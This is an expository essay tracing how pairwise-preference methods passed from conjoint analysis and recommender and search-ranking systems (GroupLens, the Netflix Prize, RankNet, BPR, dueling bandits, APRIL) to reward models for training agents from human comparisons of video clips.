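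The survey can't distinguish the two explanations because it never changes the screen on its own. To test Luce and Tukey's conditions, the researcher would have compared the screens first with the shorter battery and then with the longer one, to see whether the preferred screen stayed the same.

### Questions held back

Conjoint researchers can partly make up for the missing tests by holding some questions out of the fitting, predicting the answers, and counting how many predictions are right. In the laptop study, a good hold-out question would ask respondents to choose between the new laptop and the existing one that differs only in its screen. About the smaller screen, 60 per cent should choose it if the part-worths simply add up, and 69 per cent if respondents want the travel combination. Usually, 200 answers would be enough to distinguish the two.

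However, this test can detect a wrong model only if the competing explanations predict different answers to its questions. Both explanations of the laptop choices predict the same answers to every question in the balanced set, so another question from that set would have confirmed the wrong model.

Netzer and colleagues add that good predictions don't prove that people decide the way a model describes, and that proving it takes experiments or direct observation of the decision process. Some buyers, for example, rule out any laptop above a certain price, however long its battery lasts, before they compare the rest. Researchers have built models for such rules, and others that replace straight lines with flexible curves. One of the flexible-curve models predicted held-out choices 10 to 20 per cent better.

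### The option to buy nothing

The forecast of 43 per cent is a share of the people who buy one of the three laptops. If respondents must always pick a laptop, the survey doesn't measure how many people would buy one at all. Researchers therefore often add the option of buying none and give it a score. If that score were 2.0 in the original version of the study, 44 per cent of people would buy nothing and only 24 per cent would buy the new laptop.

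The no-choice option also provides a reference point that comparisons between products lack. If a laptop scores below it, the typical respondent would rather buy nothing than buy that laptop, even if it beats every other laptop in the survey. An annotator who can only mark the better of two chatbot answers cannot report that both are bad. The reference point is still rough in a survey, because respondents don't have to pay for the products they choose.

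### Part-worths for each person

The calculations so far have pooled everyone's answers. Companies often want separate estimates for each person, for instance to find groups of customers with similar tastes, but a single respondent gives very little evidence. *A Machine Learning Approach to Conjoint Analysis* (Chapelle and Harchaoui, 2004) analysed eleven commercial surveys in which the products had between 13 and 28 feature levels in total, but each respondent had answered only 6 to 15 questions. Even in the small laptop study, if someone picks the 14-hour battery all four times, the part-worth that makes those answers most probable is infinitely large.

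Hierarchical Bayes deals with this by assuming that each person's part-worths come from a shared distribution, usually a bell curve around the population average. The model estimates the average, the spread and the individual values together, so each respondent's estimate is a compromise between their own answers and what is typical of everyone else.

A simplified calculation shows how the compromise works. Suppose the longer battery is worth 1.0 on average, with a variance of 0.5 between people. One respondent's answers point to a value of 2.5, but there are so few of them that this figure has an error variance of 1.0. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives (2.5/1.0 + 1.0/0.5)/(1/1.0 + 1/0.5) = 1.5. If the respondent answers more questions, which still point to 2.5, and the error variance falls to 0.25, the estimate rises to 2.0. The more questions a person answers, the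 more the estimate reflects their own answers rather than the average.

In 2008, Netzer and colleagues described hierarchical Bayes as the standard method of estimation, but it has weaknesses. If the population consists of two opposed camps, a single bell curve pulls everyone's estimates towards a middle position that hardly anyone holds. Netzer and colleagues also report that a bell curve for part-worths can imply absurd willingness to pay for some people. Willingness to pay is the part-worth of a feature divided by the weight on price, so it becomes enormous when someone's price weight is close to zero.

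### Machine learning takes up the problem

Chapelle and Harchaoui presented conjoint analysis to machine-learning researchers as a promising field for their tools. One of their proposals treated it as a classification problem. As in logistic regression, the researcher subtracts the features of the rejected laptop from those of the chosen one and looks for weights that make the weighted sum of the differences positive. A choice from a basket of four products gives three sets of differences, one for each rejected product.

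Chapelle and Harchaoui found the weights with a support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible while allowing some mistakes and penalizing them. They note that researchers in psychometrics had long known how to turn preferences into classification, and that others had recently applied support vector machines to one conjoint respondent at a time. Their own version also used other people's answers, with a setting for how much weight these should get. The setting ranges from estimating each respondent's part-worths separately to assuming that everyone has the same ones, as a standard reward model does.

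Their second proposal was a faster form of hierarchical Bayes. The usual software draws thousands of random samples to map out which part-worths are plausible. Chapelle and Harchaoui looked only for the most probable values, and assumed the same spread for every part-worth. Their program minimises the sum, over all respondents, of

−log(chance of the person's actual choices) + (squared distance between the person's part-worths and the average).

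The method estimates each person's preferences with the average held fixed, then recalculates the average, and repeats these steps. On the eleven commercial datasets, this took 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 19 minutes for the standard software.

The fast version was somewhat less accurate than the standard one. On questions not used for fitting, it made fewer errors on five datasets, the same number on one and more on five. Where it did better, its error rate was at most four percentage points lower, but on one dataset it got 40 per cent of the choices wrong, compared with 25 per cent for the standard version. The support vector machine did well on simulated consumers but less well on real ones, where it was more accurate than the standard software on two datasets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on eight.

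Chapelle and Harchaoui also dropped the no-choice option, one of the older field's safeguards. Their methods couldn't handle it, so they deleted every question in which a respondent had refused all the products. If this left too few questions to test predictions about a respondent, they removed that person from the data. The error rates therefore measure how well the methods predict which product people take when they take one, not whether they buy at all. The deletions most affected respondents who disliked what was on offer.

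A third experiment tested adaptive questions, which a program chooses based on a respondent's earlier answers. Conjoint researchers already used them, and machine-learning researchers call the same idea active learning. The program always offered products whose estimated values were as close together as possible, since choices between products of very different value are easy to predict. The test used 100 simulated consumers, each answering 16 questions about products with four features.

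When the simulated answers were reliable, adaptive questions reduced the average error in the part-worths from 0.45 to 0.34 if tastes varied widely, and from 0.29 to 0.24 if they varied less. When the answers were noisy, adaptive questions only matched the standard balanced design if tastes varied widely and did worse if they varied less, with an error of 0.66 compared with 0.61 for the balanced design. The program was choosing its next question from estimates that were mostly noise. Adaptive questions can also bias the results, which this kind of simulation doesn't cover.

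### Generated pictures and simulated respondents

Current software still uses many established methods of survey design. The open-source platform that Brauner released in 2026 limits a survey to six features with two to four levels each, because respondents tire quickly beyond that. Its main novelty is that it can have a language model describe each product or an image model draw it, since a table of features encourages some people to look at one or two rows and ignore the rest.

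Generated pictures may make the choices more natural, but they weaken researchers' control over how the options differ, which makes the part-worths harder to interpret. If the image model draws the more independent of two care robots with a friendlier face, respondents may choose that robot for its face rather than its independence. Researchers can inspect the pictures and replace bad ones, and the platform saves every picture and the instructions used to generate it.

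In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) replaced human respondents with "digital twins" of the 200 most active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. Each twin was the language model GPT-5.1 with access to up to 1,000 of one member's posts. Before answering a question, it retrieved the posts most relevant to the features in that question. Without the posts, the model gave much the same answers regardless of which member it was simulating.

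The survey followed the same plan as the laptop study. Five features with two levels each make 32 possible monitors, which the researchers arranged in 16 pairs of opposites. From the twins' 3,200 answers, they estimated that panel type accounted for 33 per cent of the features' total importance, resolution for 29 per cent and screen shape for only 1 per cent. They also tried larger choice sets and rankings, but the twins answered pairs more consistently.

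To check the twins, Xuan and colleagues found 163 posts in which members had said which of two levels of a feature they preferred, such as one type of panel over another. Each twin predicted the preference from the member's earlier posts alone. The paper reports an accuracy of 87.73 per cent, but it also reports 149 correct answers out of 163, which would be 91.4 per cent. Either figure is far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However, the paper doesn't compare the twins with a program that always picks the more popular level, which might also beat 50 per cent.

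The check is also easier than the survey. Predicting that someone likes a certain panel doesn't show how much resolution they would give up to get it, and conjoint analysis is designed to measure such trade-offs. Another concern is that the fitted equation has a constant of 0.795, which is larger than the effect of any feature. Because every question pairs a monitor with its opposite, the features are unlikely to explain all of the constant, and the twins may have tended to pick whichever monitor came first. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared the twins' survey choices with those of the real members, which would require asking the people who wrote the posts the same 16 questions.

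## How did recommender systems turn behaviour into a training signal?

Conjoint researchers choose which products respondents compare, but a recommender system has to work with whatever evidence its users leave, and most users have never tried most of the catalogue. Between 1994 and 2009, recommender systems began to use clicks, purchases and viewing as well as ratings. They also moved from predicting how many stars someone would give a film to predicting which of two films they would prefer. During this period, builders of search engines and recommender systems arrived at the loss function that reward models use today.

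### Readers who rated the news

By 1994, Usenet, a worldwide discussion network, had more than 8,000 groups, and readers had to sift through many articles to find a few good ones. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system that let readers rate articles from 1 to 5 and predicted how they would rate articles they hadn't read. Researchers call this collaborative filtering because the predictions come from other readers' ratings rather than the words in the article.

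The method relies on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will agree again. For each pair of readers, the program calculates the correlation between their earlier ratings, from −1 for opposite tastes to 1 for identical ones. Suppose Clara's average rating is 3. Dan, whose correlation with Clara is 1, rates a new article one point above his own average. Eve, whose correlation with Clara is −0.5, rates it two points below hers. The prediction for Clara is 3 + (1 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−2))/(1 + 0.5), or about 4.3. Eve's low rating raises the prediction because her correlation with Clara is negative.

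All that matters is how far a rating is above or below the rater's own average, so harsh and generous raters can still help predict each other's ratings. If two readers agree perfectly but one uses only scores from 3 to 5 and the other only 1 to 3, a 5 from the first predicts a 3 from the second.

Getting people to rate at all was harder. Reading and rating an article mostly helps others, so each reader does better by waiting for someone else to do it first. In a four-person pilot test, the participants gave up on a busy film group because none of them would read a quarter of its daily articles. A later seven-week trial by Miller, Riedl and Konstan had 250 users and more than 20,000 articles. The 1994 software also recorded how many seconds a reader spent on each article, which took no effort from anyone, but the servers didn't yet use these times in their predictions.

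### A table with most of its cells empty

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' star ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. It released more than 100 million ratings from about 500,000 customers, covering over 17,000 films. In a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, only about one cell in 85 would contain a rating.

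Matrix factorisation fills in the rest by giving every user and every film a few numbers of their own. The simplest version uses one number each, shown here in brackets:

| | *Lethal Weapon* (1) | *Independence Day* (0.5) | *The Princess Diaries* (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (2) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Omar (−2) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Lily (1) | 4 | ? | 2 |

Each rating in this invented table is 3 plus the user's number times the film's number. Maya's rating of *Independence Day* is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The program starts with only the eight ratings and has to find the numbers in brackets. Once it has them, it can predict that Lily would give *Independence Day* 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 stars. The films' numbers have something to do with action, but the program finds them only by looking for numbers that fit the ratings.

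Real systems use perhaps 20 to 100 numbers for each user and each film, multiply each of the user's numbers by the film's corresponding number, and add up the products. In the language of conjoint analysis, a film's numbers are its features and a user's numbers are that person's part-worths. A conjoint researcher chooses the features in advance, but matrix factorisation learns both the features and the part-worths from the same ratings.

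The program finds the numbers by minimising the squared errors on the known ratings plus a penalty on large numbers. If a user has rated only three films, the penalty keeps that user's numbers close to zero, so the predictions stay close to what most people think of each film. Hierarchical Bayes does much the same for a respondent who has answered few questions.

Koren and colleagues found that much of the variation in ratings did not depend on particular tastes. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, then the best first guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. The factors only have to explain the remaining variation. On the Netflix data, the most important factor separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious films with strong female leads. The second separated quirky independent films from mainstream ones. *Annie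 Hall* and *Citizen Kane* scored similarly on both, and only a third factor separated them.

The contest measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Netflix's own system scored 0.9514 stars, so a team needed 0.8563 or lower to win. In July 2009 a merged team that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky reached 0.8554 on the ratings used for the public rankings. Twenty minutes later, a rival team submitted an entry that matched the winner's error on the final test to four decimal places.

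Netflix never used the system that won the Netflix Prize. Amatriain gives the company's account in *Big & Personal*. Netflix did adopt two of the 107 algorithms in the entry that won the first year's progress prize. It also tested some of the new methods in the final winning entry, which blended hundreds of models, but the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering effort.

### Noise in the ratings

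The teams were also approaching what researchers call the magic barrier, a limit that no algorithm could pass. People who rate the same film twice don't always give it the same number of stars, and a program can't predict this random variation. Amatriain, who had studied the noise in film ratings in 2009, writes that the barrier was relatively close to the prize threshold, which may explain why the last small improvements took so much work.

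If a person's ratings of the same film vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, no model can remove that part of the error. Squared errors add up, so the removable part of Netflix's original error was the square root of 0.9514² − 0.8², or 0.51 stars. The same calculation gives 0.30 for the winning entry. On this assumption, a 10 per cent improvement in the measured error removed about 40 per cent of the removable error. Annotators' inconsistency similarly limits how well a reward model can predict their choices.

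Some of the apparent noise in ratings has identifiable causes. Koren and colleagues note that someone who used to give an average film four stars may now give it three, that people rate films relative to others they have rated recently, and that a different member of the household may be doing the rating. Their most accurate models let a user's average rating and tastes change over time.

Ratings also depend on the recommender itself. Cosley and colleagues found in 2003 that displaying a predicted rating pulls people's own ratings towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Random noise largely averages out over many ratings, but anchoring doesn't, because it pushes them all towards the prediction. It also makes a system look more accurate than it is, since the predictions have partly influenced the ratings used to test them. GroupLens displayed its predicted scores in the list of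 articles, where readers saw them before reading or rating anything.

### Learning from viewing alone

Hu and colleagues trained their television recommender on viewing records instead of ratings. The records covered four weeks, about 300,000 set-top boxes and some 17,000 programmes. A model trained on ratings can ignore the programmes a viewer hasn't rated. A model trained on viewing records also has to use the programmes that weren't watched, because if it were fitted only to what people watched, it would predict that everyone likes every programme.

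Their solution was to turn each cell into two numbers. The first is a guess at the person's preference, which is 1 if they watched any of the programme and 0 if they didn't. The second is the confidence in that guess, which in the simplest version is 1 + 40r, where r is the number of times the person watched the programme. A programme they never watched gets a confidence of 1, and one they watched right through once gets 41. The model then fits user and programme numbers as before, but over all of the roughly five billion cells, and multiplies each squared error by the confidence. An error on a programme someone watched right through once therefore counts 41 times as much as an equal error on one they never watched.

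The researchers also corrected for televisions left on unwatched. If nobody had changed the channel, they halved the weight of the third programme in a row and reduced the weight of the fifth to almost nothing.

To test the model, they ranked all the programmes for each user and checked where in the list the programmes that the user watched the following week appeared. They left out programmes the user had watched in the previous four weeks, since these are easy to predict. A random ranking would put the watched programmes 50 per cent of the way down the list on average. Ranking by popularity put them at 16.5 per cent, and the full model with 100 factors put them at 8.6 per cent.

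Separating preference from confidence improved the results. A model that treated the amount of viewing as the strength of the preference did worse, at 13.4 per cent, as did one that used the ones and zeros without any confidence, at 10.5 per cent. But the test measures only how well a model predicts viewing. Hu and colleagues point out that a recommender is supposed to lead people to things they would otherwise have missed, and that this is hard to measure without studying users in depth.

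### Why order replaced stars

A system that shows people a list needs to get the order right, and more accurate rating predictions don't guarantee that. Suppose someone would give one film 4 stars and another 5. A program that predicts 4.5 and 4.4 has a root mean squared error of only 0.55 but puts the wrong film first, while another that predicts 3 and 4 has an error of 1 but orders them correctly.

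Amatriain calls error in predicting ratings a proxy that Netflix chose because it was easy to measure. By 2013 the company was ranking titles by how likely a member was to play and enjoy them. In the simplest ranking formula, a title's score is a weighted sum of its popularity and the member's predicted rating, and a program learns the weights from past behaviour. Netflix added many other signals, including searches and how long people spent on a page.

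Researchers had already worked on the ordering problem for search engines. In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999), Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer studied documents that people had labelled as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. They assumed that each document had a hidden utility, took every pair with different labels, and looked for weights that gave the document with the better label the higher utility. They called this task preference learning. As in conjoint analysis, the model works on the difference between the two options' features.

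### What a click shows

Labels from experts are expensive, whereas a search engine records clicks for almost nothing. But *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) explains why a clicked link can't simply be treated as relevant. Users mostly look at the top of the list and click the most promising links there, however good or bad the list is. In an earlier experiment with about 1,400 queries for each of three ranking methods, people judged the methods to be substantially different in quality, yet the average position of the links they clicked was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3.

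Joachims therefore read clicks as comparisons. Suppose a user clicks the first, third and seventh links. If they read from top to bottom, they saw the second link before clicking the third and passed it over. So the third link is probably better than the second, and the seventh is probably better than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The click on the first link gives no comparison, because there was no link above it to skip. In *Reliable Feedback from Clicking Behavior in Adaptive WWW Search*, Joachims later reported an eye-tracking study which found that these comparisons are accurate. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) extended the idea to series of searches in which people reword the same question.

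Every comparison this rule produces contradicts the order on the screen, since the preferred link is always the lower one. A program that learned only from these comparisons could drift far from a ranking that was mostly good. For every clicked link, Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons in which that link was preferred to another picked at random. This kept the new ranking fairly close to the original. The penalty in RLHF has the same purpose, though it works differently.

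Joachims used a support vector machine trained on pairs, similar to the one Herbrich and colleagues had used. He trained it on 260 queries from about 20 people, mostly artificial intelligence researchers and students in Dortmund. The weights can be interpreted, as part-worths can. Pages scored higher if their titles matched the query or if they came from CiteSeer, a site for scientific papers, and lower if they had long web addresses. These weights suited this group but might have suited few others.

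### RankNet

Microsoft had experts rate how well web pages matched a query, on a scale from 1 to 5. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, used these labels to train RankNet, a neural network that takes 569 measurements of a query and a page and produces one score. Training used pairs of pages that had come up for the same query. If page A had the better label, the loss was

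−log σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

Here σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. When the network ranks a pair in the wrong order, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the two scores, so a few bad labels do less damage than they would with squared errors. RankNet could also learn from a tie or, if several people had compared the same pair, from the percentage who preferred A.

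RankNet uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a neural network supplying the scores. Burges and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper but considered its assumptions too restrictive. Their example was a ranking in which A certainly beats B, B certainly beats C and A certainly beats C, which no set of Bradley-Terry strengths can reproduce exactly. Strengths of a million, a thousand and one come very close, though, and RankNet can't reach complete certainty either unless the gaps between its scores are infinite. Burges and colleagues credited Herbrich's group with the idea of training on pairs.

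*RankNet*, a Microsoft Research retrospective by Burges, reports that the network trained in a couple of hours on one machine, while the previous system had taken several days on a cluster. But RankNet's loss gave as much weight to correcting pairs far down the list as to correcting pairs at the top, where users look. Its successor, LambdaRank, weighted each pair by how much swapping the two pages would improve the whole list, with the most emphasis on the first few results. A reward model has a similar mismatch, because it learns from all kinds of pairs but the system trained on it is optimised towards the highest-scoring answers.

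### Items that people used and items they did not

RankNet learned one ranking for everybody. In *BPR* (Bayesian Personalized Ranking), Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) used the pairwise loss to learn a separate ranking for each person from their purchases and viewing. They objected to filling the empty cells of the table with zeros, as Hu and colleagues had done, because those cells include every item the system might later recommend. A model flexible enough to fit the zeros perfectly would give every unused item the same score and couldn't rank them.

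BPR instead draws a random user, one item they have used and one they haven't, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the first item's score relative to the second. Training never compares two unused items, so the model gets no direct training on the pairs it will later rank. The scores come from matrix factorisation or another standard model, with a penalty on large parameter values.

The loss has the same form as the one for reward models:

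| | RankNet | BPR | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same within a pair | The query | The user | The question |
| Option A | The page with the better label | An item the user has used | The answer the annotator chose |
| Option B | The page with the worse label | An item the user has not used | The answer the annotator rejected |
| What computes the score s | A small neural network | The user's numbers times the item's numbers | A language model with a scoring layer |
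| Loss for one pair | −log σ(s(A) − s(B)) | −log σ(s(A) − s(B)) | −log σ(s(A) − s(B)) |
| Why A counts as better | An expert rated both pages | The program presumes it | An annotator compared both answers |

The methods differ in the last row. The annotator read both answers, and Joachims could at least argue that the user had seen the skipped link. In BPR, the user may not have made a choice at all, because they may never have heard of the unused item, which they might have loved. BPR doesn't account for whether the system ever showed it to them. A large gap in BPR scores therefore means that the user is much more likely to use one item than the other, but not necessarily that they like it more.

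Even so, the presumption worked well for predicting use. Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on 426,612 purchases from an online shop and on a sample of the Netflix data with the stars removed. They hid one item from each user's history and measured how often the model scored it above an item the user hadn't used. On the Netflix sample, matrix factorisation trained with BPR needed only 8 factors to match the weighted squared-error method with 128.

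They also calculated that no single ranking shown to all users, including one chosen with knowledge of the hidden answers, could order more than 88 per cent of the pairs in the Netflix sample correctly. Even simple personalised methods did better.

The BPR paper cites RankNet but not Bradley and Terry. It assumes the logistic formula and derives the loss from it by maximum likelihood. So the formula reached recommender systems with little mention of its origins in taste tests and chess tournaments, and without the tests Bradley had used to check its fit.

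### Comparisons made live

To test whether the learned search engine was better than Google, Joachims merged the results of both into one list. However far down the list users read, they had seen almost equal numbers of top results from each engine, and the page didn't show which engine had supplied each link. If users clicked more of one engine's links, they presumably preferred its ranking. Researchers now call this method interleaving. The learned ranking got more clicks on 29 queries and Google on 13, while the other 46 were tied or got no clicks. Against Microsoft's search engine, the learned ranking got more clicks on 18 queries and fewer on 4.

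A company can use interleaving to find out which of two finished rankings is better. In 2009 Yisong Yue and Joachims framed learning from such comparisons as what they called the dueling bandits problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a program repeatedly chooses an option, receives a number such as a payout, and has to find the best option without wasting too many turns on bad ones. In the dueling version, it chooses two options each time and learns only which one won.

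For a search engine, the options are different ways of weighting the features of a page. The program changes its weights slightly in a random direction and interleaves the old and new results for the next query. If the new version wins, the program moves its weights a small step in that direction. Otherwise, it keeps the old ones. Because the program only compares rankings, it never needs an absolute measure of how good a ranking is.

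The measure of the program's performance is regret, the total amount by which the options it tried fell short of the best one, counting both options in every duel. Adaptive conjoint surveys also choose each question based on earlier answers, but they can ask about two bad laptops if the answer is informative, whereas a search engine that tries two bad rankings gives poor results to someone who is looking for something.

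## By what route did these methods reach the training of agents?

A search engine can easily collect comparisons from its users. Teaching a robot by comparison is slower, because someone has to watch each attempt before judging it, so researchers looked for ways to learn from fewer judgements. Between 2007 and 2017 they carried one such method from computer graphics and product recommendation to simulated robots, and they acknowledge most of the steps in their papers. Christiano and colleagues took the Bradley-Terry formula separately, directly from the statisticians' 1952 paper.

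### An artist choosing between two images

A graphics artist who wants a surface to look metallic has to set parameters with names like "Fresnel reflectance coefficient". The artist can recognise the right surface but doesn't know which numbers produce it. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (2007), Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh proposed showing the artist two images at a time and asking which is better.

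They modelled the answers as Thurstone had in Case V, giving each image a value and assuming equal, normally distributed noise. They credited Thurstone and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, cited McFadden's Nobel lecture on random utility models, and mentioned the Bradley-Terry formula as an alternative. They mentioned marketing only as a possible application and cited no conjoint studies. The closest work they cited is an economics dissertation on paired-comparison choice experiments.

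They also changed the aim. A conjoint researcher wants accurate part-worths for the whole range of products, because a manager may ask about any of them. Brochu and colleagues only wanted to find the best image, so they saw no point in asking many questions about surfaces the artist would never choose. They estimated values with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with a measure of uncertainty for each estimate. The program then looked for the image with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the current favourite, counting zero whenever it would be worse.

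Five people tested the method by searching for a target image among 38 materials, with 50 trials for each way of choosing the images. They needed an average of 8.6 clicks when the program chose images by expected improvement, 17.9 when it showed the image it was most uncertain about, and 18.4 when it spread its images across the range. Showing the most uncertain image was therefore a poor way to find what people wanted. But the participants were matching a picture that the researchers had given them, which is easier than working out what they themselves liked.

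### A question that is also a recommendation

An online shop that shows a customer several laptops wants to include one that the customer will like and to learn from the customer's choice. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found that the same set of laptops can serve both purposes.

Suppose the value of a laptop x is a weighted sum of its features, written w·x, as in conjoint analysis. The program doesn't know the customer's weights w, but it has a probability for each possibility. If the customer always picks the best laptop on offer, the expected utility of selection (EUS) of laptops A and B is

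EUS(A, B) = the average, over the possible weights w, of whichever is larger, w·A or w·B.

Suppose the program rates laptops from 0 to 10 for battery life and for speed. It assigns a 50% chance that the customer gives battery life a weight of 0.8 and speed 0.2, and a 50% chance of the reverse. The customer's favourite so far scores 5 on both features, and the program has two candidates to show beside it.

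| | Value if battery matters more | Value if speed matters more | Average value | EUS when shown with the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite so far (5 and 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | |
| All-rounder (5.5 and 5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Long-life laptop (9 and 0) | 7.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 |

The long-life laptop is the better one to show beside the favourite, even though the program would pick the all-rounder if it had to recommend one laptop without asking anything. A customer who cares about battery life gains 2.2 from the long-life laptop, and one who cares about speed can keep the favourite, so the average is (7.2 + 5.0)/2 = 6.1. The choice also shows which kind of customer this is. Showing the all-rounder would not, because both kinds would prefer it to the favourite. The average gain of 1.1 over the favourite is the expected improvement that Brochu and colleagues used, so the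 two rules are closely related.

Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the set with the highest expected utility of selection (EUS) is also the most useful question to ask next. They illustrate this in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020) with three products, one perfect and two worthless. Any two of them have a two-in-three chance of including the perfect one, so a program that asks the customer to compare two products and recommends the winner is right two times in three. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant doubles the chance of winning a car by switching doors.

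The result also saves computation. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report that an exact search for the best question about 506 products took two weeks, while their shortcut took 0.05 seconds. The shortcut replaces each product in a set with the one that would be best if the customer chose that product, and repeats this until the set stops changing. It can stop at a set that isn't the best. The theorem covers only the next question, not a series of questions. If customers make mistakes as the logistic formula predicts, the best set to recommend is only close to being the best question to ask.

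### Did the rule come from conjoint analysis?

Any influence of marketing research on robot training would have to have come through these recommender papers, so their references matter. In 2011 Viappiani and Boutilier wrote that choice questions are common in conjoint analysis and product design, and they cited a textbook on stated choice methods by Louviere, Hensher and Swait. So they knew of conjoint analysis before anyone applied their rule to robots. The textbook may not count as a source on conjoint analysis, though, because Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, reject that label for the kind of choice experiment Louviere helped to develop.

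In the 2020 paper, Viappiani and Boutilier also cite a more specific source, a 2004 article by Toubia, Hauser and Simester on adaptive conjoint analysis, partly to contrast it with their own approach. They list it among methods that reduce uncertainty about a person's weights as quickly as possible, whereas they want only information that improves the recommendation. In the laptop example, they would consider a question that settled the exact weight on speed useless if the customer ended up with the same laptop.

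Other researchers also treat the fields as related. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), which builds directly on the 2010 paper, lists decision analysis, marketing science and AI as fields that use such questions. Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues (2020) describe their recommender's comparisons as "in the spirit of choice-based conjoint analysis". These citations show that recommender researchers knew conjoint analysis and asked the same kind of question, but not that the rule for choosing the next question came from marketing. The idea of valuing a question by how much its answer would improve a decision came from decision analysis.

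### From products to robots

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wanted to train swarms of robots. An expert can see whether a swarm is behaving well but can't easily write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do. So the robot shows the expert a behaviour, and the expert judges whether it is better than the best one so far. The program then updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and looks for a new behaviour to try.

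Akrour and colleagues name the image-tuning work of Brochu and colleagues and the recommender work of Viappiani and Boutilier as sources of this method. They write that the Bayesian approach in both "will inspire" their algorithm. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) also groups APRIL with Viappiani and Boutilier's papers as work that uses EUS.

Like a conjoint model, APRIL scores each option with a weighted sum of features. Nobody chooses the features, though. The program groups similar sensor and motor readings into states, and describes a behaviour by the share of time the robot spends in each state. To find the weights w, it minimises

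½ × (the sum of the squared weights) + C × (the sum of the shortfalls).

A shortfall occurs whenever the behaviour the expert preferred doesn't score at least 1 more than the other, and C sets how much shortfalls matter. This is the ranking support vector machine that Joachims had trained on search-engine clicks, and Akrour and colleagues cite his later papers on such methods. So the fitting procedure came from search engines, and this route is equally well documented.

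Ideally, the program would then show the expert the behaviour with the highest EUS when paired with the best one so far. But a robot's behaviour can have far more features than a laptop, so averaging over all possible weights would take too long. Instead, APRIL fits the weights twice for each candidate, once as if the expert preferred the new behaviour and once as if the expert preferred the old one. It treats the answer that fits the earlier judgements better as more likely. This makes the calculation feasible but gives up the guarantees that Viappiani and Boutilier proved.

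Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two simulated problems, choosing drug doses for cancer patients and driving an underpowered car up a hill. In both, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's demonstration. But the expert judging the comparisons was a program that always followed a fixed rule, such as preferring the treatment with the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. The tests therefore show that a few accurate answers can be enough, but not whether people would answer that accurately.

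### Clips instead of whole performances

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as APRIL and a 2014 sequel by the same group. They kept the cycle of acting, asking and refitting but replaced most of the parts:

| | Image tuning, 2007 | Product recommendation, 2010 | APRIL, 2012 | Video clips, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Two images | Two or more products | A new behaviour and the best so far | Two short clips |
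| What computes the value | A Gaussian process | Usually a weighted sum of features | A weighted sum of features | A neural network |
| How the model allows for mistakes | Normal noise | Constant or logistic noise | A penalty for each shortfall | Logistic noise plus 10 per cent random answers |
| How the program picks the next question | Expected improvement | EUS | An approximation to EUS | Disagreement between networks |
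| Who answered in the tests | Five people | Simulated customers | A simulated expert | Contractors, the researchers and a simulated judge |

APRIL's expert judged whole performances, but in 2017 contractors compared clips of a second or two. The shorter clips required about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time. Longer clips gave more information each but less per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could understand without a long pause.

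Three processes ran at the same time. The policy practised to raise its predicted reward, the program sent pairs of clips from this practice to a person, and the reward model learned from the person's choices. The reward model assigned a reward to every moment, although people judged only whole clips. A clip's score was the sum of these rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula used the difference between two clips' scores to predict which one the person would choose.

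The researchers then adjusted the formula for careless answers. If people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, the chance of choosing the better clip is 0.05 plus 0.9 times the formula's prediction. For a score gap of 2, this lowers the predicted chance from 88 per cent to 84, and no gap can raise it above 95 per cent. Viappiani and Boutilier had also analysed a constant rate of mistakes, but Christiano and colleagues don't credit anyone for this adjustment.

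People could also mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers left incomparable pairs out of the training data, much as Chapelle and Harchaoui had deleted conjoint questions in which respondents refused every product. The reward model therefore learned nothing from the pairs that people found hardest to judge, but it still scored that kind of behaviour, and the policy was trained to raise that score.

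With 700 human comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that received the true reward on simulated robotics tasks. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers were more useful than the program's on a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the contractors had instructions to favour clips in which it stood upright. But each result with human answers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the answers on two of the eight tasks.

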